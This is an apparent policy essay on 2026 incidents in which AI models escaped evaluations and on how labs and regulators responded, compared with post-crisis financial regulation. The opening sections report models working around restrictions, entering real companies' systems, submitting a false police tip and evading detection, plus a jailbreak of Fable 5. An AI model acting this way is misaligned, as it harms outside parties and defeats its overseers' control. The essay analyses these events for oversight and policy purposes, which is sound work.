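On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and ordinary internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

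In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip could have wasted a week of a detective's time, and the police could judge much better than Anthropic whether it had.

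Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Four labs were affected in one summer, which is more plausibly explained by models becoming capable enough to defeat testing habits the whole industry shared than by bad luck at any one lab.

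*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face breach had started a broader shift in how labs think about building more capable models safely. One unnamed source is weak evidence of an industry-wide shift, although the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with it.

### The UK institute's nine weeks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the related tests and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

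Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found that in ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and July 28. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. In several cases, though, an alert person rather than a technical barrier narrowly prevented harm. AISI notified the affected parties, including the software platform GitHub, before it published. Axios had cited the 19 actions by August 10, so disclosure took less than two weeks.

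AISI says this was not an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what they could do. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, but wrote that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Few institutions identify their own failed assumptions so plainly, and doing so is the hard part of double-loop learning.

AISI committed to making three changes before it resumed its highest-risk tests: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests while they ran, and rethinking how it designed them. Researchers would have to justify internet access, which had previously been the default. AISI would also check that each task could be solved in the intended way, because errors in the instructions had led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

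On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the three changes were in place and that most testing could resume. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work, but the decision seems to have been AISI's own. The institute described this as the first phase. According to its blog, AISI then published its views on best practice for AI developers on October 12 and a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did on October 23.

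| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security alert | OpenAI's monitoring | AISI's security team |
| Time before detection | More than a week | 15 minutes | About three days |
| Time from detection to disclosure | Two days | Less than a week | Less than two weeks |
| Main pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, two weeks | Training of the latest models, 11 days | Highest-risk security tests, about nine weeks |
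| Who decided on resuming | OpenAI | OpenAI | AISI, with help from the NCSC |

AISI's sequence is the clearest because it published its conditions first and then reported on each, while OpenAI asked people to trust its confidence. But the choice was also easier for AISI, which has no customers waiting for a product and no competitor about to release one. Its pause instead meant that for nine weeks the British government learned less about the most dangerous abilities of new models.

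### Outside reviewers, and the power to stop a run

All three institutions gathered more kinds of information than before. Anthropic and AISI both turned to METR, one of the groups OpenAI had asked to review its breach. A reviewer with access to several institutions may notice causes they share. AISI's misleading instructions and OpenAI's unsolvable tasks look like an example of a shared cause, much as an airline's two apparently unrelated accidents both turned out to involve hurry. But this approach relies heavily on one small nonprofit, which can investigate only what each institution lets it see.

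Some control at OpenAI moved downward, although threat rigidity predicts that it will move upward. The research, safety and security teams who receive a severe alert are expected to stop the run if they can't explain the alert, and the company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Much less is public about who approves a restart, the decision on which commercial pressure would be strongest. A lab could let every engineer stop a run and still leave the decision to restart it with one executive who has promised investors a release date.

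In the summer of 2026, it was new for a lab to pause its own training after an incident. Nolan describes Anthropic as only the second leading lab to reveal that it had done so. But by late September, OpenAI had paused training twice and said it expected to "hit pause" again. Pauses may be becoming OpenAI's dominant response to a breakout, as code reds became its response to competition. That would be an improvement if each pause ends with a tested repair, but a bad sign if the pauses merely get shorter and more familiar.

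The labs also adopted similar remedies. OpenAI moved training offline on October 1, and eight days later Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access in its evaluations. AISI had begun requiring a justification for such access. They may have learned from one another's reports, or the remedy may have been obvious once less drastic ones had failed.

### Why a count of incidents misleads

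It is tempting to judge whether these changes worked by counting incidents, but the count depends on how hard people look:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose labs have 100 incidents one year and detect 10% of them, so they report 10. The next year they improve both their safeguards and their monitoring. Only 60 incidents happen, but the labs detect half of them and report 30. Reports have tripled while the true number of incidents has fallen by 40%. Conversely, a lab that let its monitoring decay could report fewer incidents even as more occurred.

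After the breach, OpenAI rechecked old records with a better monitor, and AISI began auditing its past tests. Both reviews were likely to find incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. The federal website cases and the Philadelphia tip both date from the summer but became public in September and October. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show trouble continuing after the labs made their repairs, even though some of those incidents happened earlier.

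The September 20 escape is different because it happened after OpenAI's repairs. It is the best single piece of evidence that the repairs were incomplete, though one escape gives little basis for estimating how often escapes happen.

Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of runs. If the 100 incidents came from 1,000 runs and the 60 from 2,000, the true rate fell from 10% to 3%. AISI is unusual in publishing run counts. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of its 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Only one of the ten bad runs used Sol, so the other nine used Mythos 5. The rate was therefore about 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol.

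The 21% figure probably overstates how often a fresh run would go wrong, because the nine failures were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used material an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also switched off some of the models' usual safeguards, which is another reason to treat these percentages with caution.

Labs could estimate the share of incidents they detect by staging harmless ones and recording how many their monitors catch. If a monitor catches half of the staged incidents, 30 detected real incidents suggest a total of about 60. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, which seems likely when the model is trying not to be noticed, but it would still be far more informative than the raw count.

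### A warning heeded, a repair or a stunt

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and its defenders think it has acted accordingly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI's research delays and the computing power it uses for monitoring support this view, although the company itself supplied the figures and descriptions.

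A less generous reading is that the labs made a technical repair and then returned to the same race. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out before, that OpenAI always tried to patch the holes, and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI can do. The September escape fits that description well. But the new training and escalation rules go beyond patching, because they address why the models misbehaved and why managers missed the warning.

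The labs have been slower to question the deeper assumption that they can go on building more capable models as long as containment keeps up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies for preparation for advanced AI, told Booth that even best practices may not be good enough. OpenAI partly accepts this by saying it will slow its progress when safeguards fall behind, but so far the company alone has decided when the safeguards have caught up.

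The break-ins seem unlikely to have been staged, although some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported a crime to the police without knowing who had committed it, and AISI, which sells no models, saw similar behavior in its own tests. OpenAI also published an embarrassing account of warnings its staff had missed, which it would be unlikely to invent for publicity.

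A milder version of the suspicion is harder to dismiss, because even a real incident can be good publicity. A report that a model outwitted its creators makes the model look clever to customers, and OpenAI's report describes its agents' ingenuity at some length. AISI has an interest too, since every alarming result strengthens the case for funding it. Readers can partly correct for this by focusing less on what the models did and more on what the staff knew, when they knew it and who could have stopped the run.

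## How financial crises become rules, and how the rules are loosened

Financial crises have happened often enough for researchers to follow the resulting rules for decades. Some emergency rules lasted, while industry gradually weakened other rules and regulators corrected others after they worked badly.

### From event to law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when people see a problem, someone has a solution ready and the political mood favors action. A crisis can bring all three together and open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters, called such crises focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials, so an agency has no chance to study the problem quietly first.

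Lawmakers often respond to a crisis with a solution that existed before it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, traces that requirement to a 1991 law on banks. Congress extended it to public companies of all sizes, and according to Romano nobody analyzed whether it suited them. A legislature that adopts an existing proposal resembles a company that falls back on its dominant response, except that the people who have practised the response are usually advocates outside the legislature.

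Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks legislators know they are acting on poor information. But it is hard to tell frightened voters to wait for the facts. Legislators can also pass a broad law and leave the details to agencies, which lets them take credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they fail.

Blame also affects the inquiry. In *Learning under pressure*, Dekker and Hansén (2004) point out that public agencies most need to learn when politicians are scrutinizing them, yet conventional theories treat political involvement as an obstacle to learning. Scrutiny can help, because a legislative committee can demand files and fund an investigation that the agency's managers would rather avoid. It can also make officials guarded and give each party a reason to prefer the explanation that embarrasses the other. The harm is probably smaller when the investigators have no part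 in punishing anyone, as in air accident investigations.

Public attention then fades. A voter who was furious about bank bailouts in 2008 was unlikely to read a technical proposal on bank trading five years later, but the banks paid people to read all of it.

### A ratchet or a cycle

In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) describes financial regulation as a ratchet. Each crisis adds laws and regulations that are hard to remove, because repeal needs approval from both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Large companies may not want repeal once they have paid to comply. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, saying that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

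John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that financial regulation tightens after a crisis and then loosens. In his view, investors are usually too numerous and scattered to organize well, while the financial industry is cohesive and rich. A crisis reverses that advantage only briefly, so he thinks a reform that waits until everyone understands the crisis may never pass. Once the crisis passes, agencies write ambiguous rules and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress cuts back the law. Coffee calls this cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720.

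Coffee and Romano often cite the same events. Coffee says that Congress and regulators quickly relaxed the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls when it proved too expensive for small companies. Romano replies that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt only the smallest ones. In 2011, a court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not adequately analyzed its costs and benefits. Coffee treats this as a victory for the business group that sued. Romano notes that the SEC had worked on the rule for over a decade, and doubts that agencies can do better with hundreds of new rules on short deadlines.

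Romano also denies that industry's opponents are weak. Labor unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in quiet years too, and businesses often disagree among themselves. This objection is good for many laws but weaker for rules against systemic risk, the danger that one institution's failure will bring down others. Coffee points out that investors' usual representatives may side with the banks on these rules, because stricter rules can reduce lending and employment.

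### Dodd-Frank as a test

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the global financial crisis. The act is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933. It required 400 sets of final rules and 87 studies, and within a year agencies had missed 104 of the rulemaking deadlines. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, which had nearly unanimous support, Dodd-Frank passed on a party-line vote, so its opponents had good reason to reopen it when they returned to power.

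*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) lists ways in which financial rules were loosened or never completed. Regulators had drafted rules on executives' incentive pay but never adopted them, and they had relaxed the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. Congress had also raised the threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion possibly too high, so he accepts that some of the retreat was a reasonable correction.

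Romano tested the ratchet by counting words in 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She classified ten as crisis laws because Congress had passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. She counted terms that impose obligations, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", and terms that add conditions, such as "if" and "unless".

| Average per law | Ten crisis laws | Fifteen other laws |
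|---|---|---|
| Restrictive words | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words | 612 | 218 |

Both differences were statistically significant, though with so few laws, an unusually long one like Dodd-Frank can raise the average considerably. Romano's estimates also imply that the odds of an important banking law passing were nearly four times as high in a crisis period as in other years. She also counted restrictive words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015 and found that the total rose with only a few short dips, which she takes as evidence against Coffee's cycle.

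The count is good evidence that rules accumulate, but it can miss the kind of erosion that worries Coffee. Suppose a law says that a bank with at least $50 billion in assets "shall" pass an annual test. If Congress changes the figure to $250 billion, the number of restrictive words stays the same, but a bank with $200 billion no longer has to take the test. Weak enforcement doesn't change the count either. The data also end three years before Congress actually raised the threshold.

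Dodd-Frank therefore supports both accounts. The statute and most of the structure it created have been hard to remove, as Romano would expect, but the industry has loosened many of the thresholds and exemptions that determine whom the rules affect. Someone checking whether a government has kept a lesson should look at those thresholds and exemptions, since a law can stay in force while applying to fewer and fewer companies.

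Rules are not always loosened after a crisis. Coffee found no similar retreat in Europe, where reform had been slower to arrive. He suggests that no single election can change the European Union's direction as it can in the United States, which slows both lobbyists and reformers. Strictness also varies within a country. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared American rules for banks and asset managers after 2008 and attributed the differences partly to what regulators believed regulation was for.

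Coffee's claim that reform needs a crisis also looks too strong for banking, where 15 of the 25 laws Romano identifies as important were passed outside a crisis. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge and Conti-Brown, 2022) finds that crises explain securities laws well but banking laws much less well.

### What an expiry date would do

Romano's remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire after five or six years unless Congress renews it. She would have an independent panel review the law first, using criteria written into the law. Congress would then have to vote on the panel's recommendation. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done.

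Coffee objects that the review would come just when the public had stopped watching and industry had regained its influence. Romano answers that, if Coffee is right, industry already gets what it wants in obscure agency proceedings, and that it would find public hearings harder to control.

Dodd-Frank shows why it matters whether a law expires or continues by default. A six-year review would have fallen in July 2016, when Republicans controlled Congress and a Democrat was president. The law had no sunset clause, so it stayed in place despite the deadlock. If it had been due to expire, the side less concerned about losing it could have demanded large concessions for renewing it. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring a review and a vote but keeping the law in force if the vote failed, though the review would then be easier to ignore.

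Experience with sunset clauses is mildly encouraging. Thirty-five American states adopted them for their agencies in the late 1970s. Romano reports that the reviews improved how some agencies operated and closed others, though no major ones. Enthusiasm waned, Romano adds, because the reviews took time and money. So a sunset clause need not be a disguised repeal, but a review panel without staff or funds will probably achieve little.

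### The flash crash and its repairs

Stock-market regulators came close to Romano's ideal in one narrow area. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell almost 1,000 points from the previous day's close, and much of the drop and recovery took place within minutes. Some shares in sound companies traded for a penny. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission later reported that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. Exchanges canceled those trades.

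Since the crash of 1987, American markets had used circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a steep fall. They did not trip on May 6 because the overall decline was too small. On June 10, the SEC approved a pilot of circuit breakers for individual stocks in the S&P 500. If a stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. In September, the SEC extended the pilot to the Russell 1000, an index of larger companies, and to some exchange-traded funds, baskets of securities that trade like a single stock.

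The regulators published their main report on the crash on September 30, more than three months after the first rule. The report emphasized a large automated sale of futures contracts, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. A circuit breaker limits the damage from a sudden fall whatever caused it, so regulators didn't need a settled explanation before adopting one. The rule is therefore an exception to Romano's warning about legislating in ignorance.

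The first version was obviously flawed because a single mistaken trade could trigger it. In mid-June 2010 an erroneous trade halted trading in the Washington Post Company, the first stock to set off the new breaker. The SEC approved a replacement, called limit up-limit down, on May 31, 2012, and exchanges began using it on April 8, 2013. It prevents trades outside a moving price band instead of halting trading after one occurs. If a large company's stock has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the usual band runs from $95 to $105, and a mistaken order to sell at $80 can't go through at that price. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

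That version failed in a different way on August 24, 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Many securities had not yet opened normally, so the system calculated their bands from unreliable quotes. Trading in some of them stopped, resumed and stopped again. The halts also made funds that held the affected securities harder to value, because a fund's price depends on the prices of its holdings.

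In 2016 exchanges began using the previous day's closing price as the starting point when a stock had no opening trade. In 2017 they made trading after a pause wait until the stock's main exchange had reopened it. The SEC made the system permanent in 2019, nine years after the crash, and narrowed the opening bands, which had been double the usual width.

This is a strong case of adaptation by the four tests. Regulators gathered better data, extended a familiar tool beyond its original use, and kept revising it after it failed. It is harder to say whether the problem recurred less, because the 2015 episode was a recurrence of a sort and markets have changed in other ways since 2010.

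Three conditions made the repairs easier. The early rules were pilots with expiry dates, so regulators had to reconsider them. Every trading halt left a precise record, so regulators could study hundreds of failures from one morning in 2015. Exchanges and most traders disliked absurd prices as much as regulators did, so no powerful group had much to gain from weakening the rules.

Progress was slower where the industry had to pay for something it didn't want. In May 2010 the SEC proposed a single database of all stock orders, so that investigators would not again need months to reconstruct one afternoon's trading, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. The repairs to the circuit breakers were also mostly single-loop learning. They made sudden falls less damaging but did little to address whether trading had become too fast and too widely spread across exchanges.

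### Silicon Valley Bank and two inquiries

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew about $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

Seven weeks after SVB failed, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published an unusually critical review of the Fed's own work. The review blamed SVB's managers first, but it also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not made it fix the ones they found. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors planned to downgrade its rating for managing interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they did.

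In his review, Barr also blamed the 2018 law, the looser rules the Fed wrote under it and a shift toward less assertive supervision. SVB had roughly $210 billion in assets, so it would have faced stricter requirements under the original $50 billion threshold. That fits Coffee's account, and his warning that $250 billion might be too high looks prescient. But the stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. At the time, the Fed mostly tested banks against recessions in which interest rates fell, and SVB got into trouble because rates rose. The 2018 law also let the Fed apply tougher rules to banks above $100 billion.

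In July 2023 the Fed and two other agencies proposed stricter capital requirements, which determine how large a loss a bank can absorb. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets would have had to count certain unrealized bond losses against their capital. This change was aimed at SVB's weakness, but most of the plan came from a 2017 international agreement. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and in September 2024 Barr outlined a much softer version that kept the provision on unrealized losses. He stepped down as vice chair in February 2025, and regulators never adopted the 2023 proposal in its original form.

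In June 2023, Fed governor Michelle Bowman called for an independent inquiry into the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. She took over supervision in June 2025 and commissioned one. The investigator, Stephen Scott, promised "facts, not politics". Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, found that the main question for many people was still who was to blame.

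On September 18, 2026, Bowman announced the review's first results (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Supervisors knew about SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed but did not act appropriately, according to EconoTimes (*Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). The review also found deep cultural failures in the Fed's oversight of banks, according to Once (*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable*, 2026).

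Despite the dispute, both inquiries found that supervisors saw serious problems and moved too slowly. They differ in emphasis, in ways that suit the person in charge of each. Barr's review gave him a reason to tighten the rules, while Bowman's supports her view that supervisors needed to work differently. Campbell (2026) writes in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* that Bowman took the early findings as support for new reporting practices she had already called for.

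Some of Bowman's changes also came before the findings. In October 2025 she told staff that the Fed would cut its Washington supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026. The next month the Fed released instructions for examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. Barr's capital plan and Bowman's reorganization both applied largely older ideas to SVB's failure, as Kingdon would have expected. That doesn't make either one wrong, but neither is strong evidence of learning from SVB.

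The goal that had most clearly survived by late 2026 was for supervisors to act sooner. Barr had called for faster supervision in 2024, and EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026) reports that Bowman did the same on November 25. Five days later the Fed published testimony in which she described a restructuring of supervision that drew on the review, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

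It is too early to know whether supervisors will act faster. A smaller staff may act sooner if it stops pursuing minor faults, or it may have less time to notice major ones. The study of 34 US agencies also suggests that years of public criticism could make supervisors more rigid. A good measure of speed would be how long a bank takes to fix a serious risk after an examiner first warns about it. The number of unresolved findings is a worse measure because examiners could reduce it by writing fewer findings.

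### Oil spills, reactors and natural disasters

Finance may be unusual, so comparisons with other fields are useful. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, collects case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from minor adjustments to new laws and agencies.

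Fukushima is the clearest example, because several governments reacted to the same accident. After the meltdowns of March 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, only months after extending their lives. The United States kept its reactors running and required backup equipment for emergencies. The size of the accident can't explain these differences, so they must come from each country's politics, institutions and earlier arguments about nuclear power.

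The book also considers how governments should investigate crises, including whether to use a one-time commission or a permanent safety board. A permanent board has experienced staff from the first day and can follow up on its recommendations years later. A commission has to hire people while politicians are arguing over the cause, and then it disbands.

*Policy Shock* is less useful for judging how often disasters change policy, because it starts with famous disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoids that problem by including countries whether or not a disaster had led to reform. It covers 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). It measures policy change as the average score for 2011 to 2015 minus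 the average for 2007 to 2011.

The researchers then compared these changes with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards from 2007 to 2011, the resulting deaths and economic losses, and the number of people affected. They measured each country against its own history, because a flood that is routine in Bangladesh might be extraordinary elsewhere.

Policy scores rose in 63 of the 85 countries, but there was no evidence in the data that disasters were the cause. The correlation with the frequency and severity of hazards was very weak and slightly negative. This held for different kinds of hazard and for historical baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

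An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change. Some countries may reform after a disaster, while others may spend their money on rebuilding and put off prevention.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator during a period when it reported no change, so a score based on 22 broad activities can evidently miss a major reform in one field. The scores are also self-reported, although countries gained no money by inflating them. The study gives good reason to doubt that worse disasters generally lead to better national policy, but it can't show that particular disasters changed nothing.

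Bank failures also differ from natural hazards in that the public can blame a bank's managers and supervisors, whereas a government can blame an earthquake on nature. Having someone to blame makes a policy window more likely, but it can also turn the inquiry into an argument about who was at fault, as it did after SVB failed.

### What carries over from finance

Some of this should apply to other fields, including AI. If a safeguard would limit harm from many possible causes, regulators can adopt it temporarily before they know what caused an event, and set a date to reconsider it. They can also expect older proposals to reappear after any shock, so it makes sense to prepare good ones beforehand. Anyone who wants a rule to last should watch its thresholds and enforcement budget after public attention fades.

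Finance also has better records than most fields. Banks have filed regular reports in standard formats for generations, and exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second. Regulators could test a new price band on thousands of past trades. AI has no comparable public series, and last year's data may describe models that nobody uses anymore.

Finance also has the advantage of established supervisors. Examiners can inspect a bank's books before anything goes wrong, order changes and, with other authorities, close the bank over a weekend. The financial regulators alarmed by Mythos had direct authority over the banks that might be attacked, but not the same authority over the lab that built the model. An AI agency without the power to inspect a company or order a halt depends on the company's cooperation when the company has the most to lose by cooperating.

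Financial damage is also easier to undo. Exchanges canceled thousands of the trades from May 6, 2010, and governments can guarantee deposits after a bank fails. Nobody can recall stolen data or a dangerous model's weights once people have copied them. Traders need only a five-minute pause to notice a mistaken price, but engineers may need weeks to find out why a model broke its limits. They also have no equivalent of the previous day's closing price to use as a baseline.

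## How regulators responded to AI shocks, from ChatGPT to Mythos

Bank supervisors were already inspecting Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. Few governments had comparable oversight of OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, so regulators first used laws written for other problems.

### Italy, Brussels and Beijing after ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule and left his board to ratify it afterward. He relied on the EU's general privacy law and objected to how OpenAI had collected its training data, ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and the lack of age checks.

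OpenAI blocked Italian users and let them back on April 28, after adding an age check and a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data. One official had used a law older than ChatGPT to win these concessions within a month. But he could pursue only privacy questions, not whether ChatGPT might help someone write malware. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

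The European Union changed its thinking more and took much longer. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict rules, and a spam filter would face almost none. ChatGPT could do either job, so the draft had no obvious place for it. Governments had begun working on rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but the European Parliament went much further in 2023. The final law puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations have extra duties, such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents.

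This comes closer to double-loop learning than anything else governments did about ChatGPT, because lawmakers gave up the assumption that an AI system's danger depends on how it is used. They nearly kept that assumption in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on model makers with codes of conduct. Those duties, which lawmakers had added late, took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies under them a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, planned since 2021, have taken longer. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

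China issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, three months after publishing a draft. Companies had to submit public chatbots to a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, as China already required of influential recommendation services. China had limited political content for even longer. But officials did change the draft in response to criticism. It would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true, which no chatbot maker could do. The final version asked for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. In September 2025, China added a requirement to label AI-generated content.

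### Alarm at Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to prepare for hackers using such a model. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were already in town.

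Five chief executives attended the meeting, which, as Ovais Rehman Shah points out in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, produced no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later steal from one of the banks, nobody will be able to establish exactly what its chief executive was told. Shah wants regulators to decide in advance when to call such a meeting and who must come, and to send each bank a confidential summary for its board. Officials may prefer to leave no record that a court could demand. But the banks' lawyers are presumably writing their own versions, and whoever runs the Treasury when the next such model appears will want to know what the last warning achieved.

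President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Labs could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Taking part was voluntary, and Trump stated that this part of the order did not authorize mandatory licensing. He also ordered a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

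The order was a change of direction for an administration that took office intending to dismantle AI regulation. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) recall that Trump had rescinded a 2023 order requiring labs to share safety-test information with the government. He was now asking labs to share some of the same information voluntarily.

### The shutdown of June 12

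Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with an export-control letter, but Anthropic says the letter did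 not arrive until 5:21 p.m. The letter took effect immediately, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models. The letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

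Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly", according to *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* in Tom's Hardware.

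Anthropic replied that there was little to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and other public models could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that defenders ask AI such questions all the time.

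### Eighteen days

The controls lasted 18 days according to statements by Anthropic and Lutnick, though accounts range from two weeks to almost 20 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates them from June 12 to June 30. Lutnick wrote on June 30 that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable's users had to wait until July 1. The two-week figure fits only a partial release on June 26, when Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again.

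By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with testing
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards
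- staff and computing power for joint research
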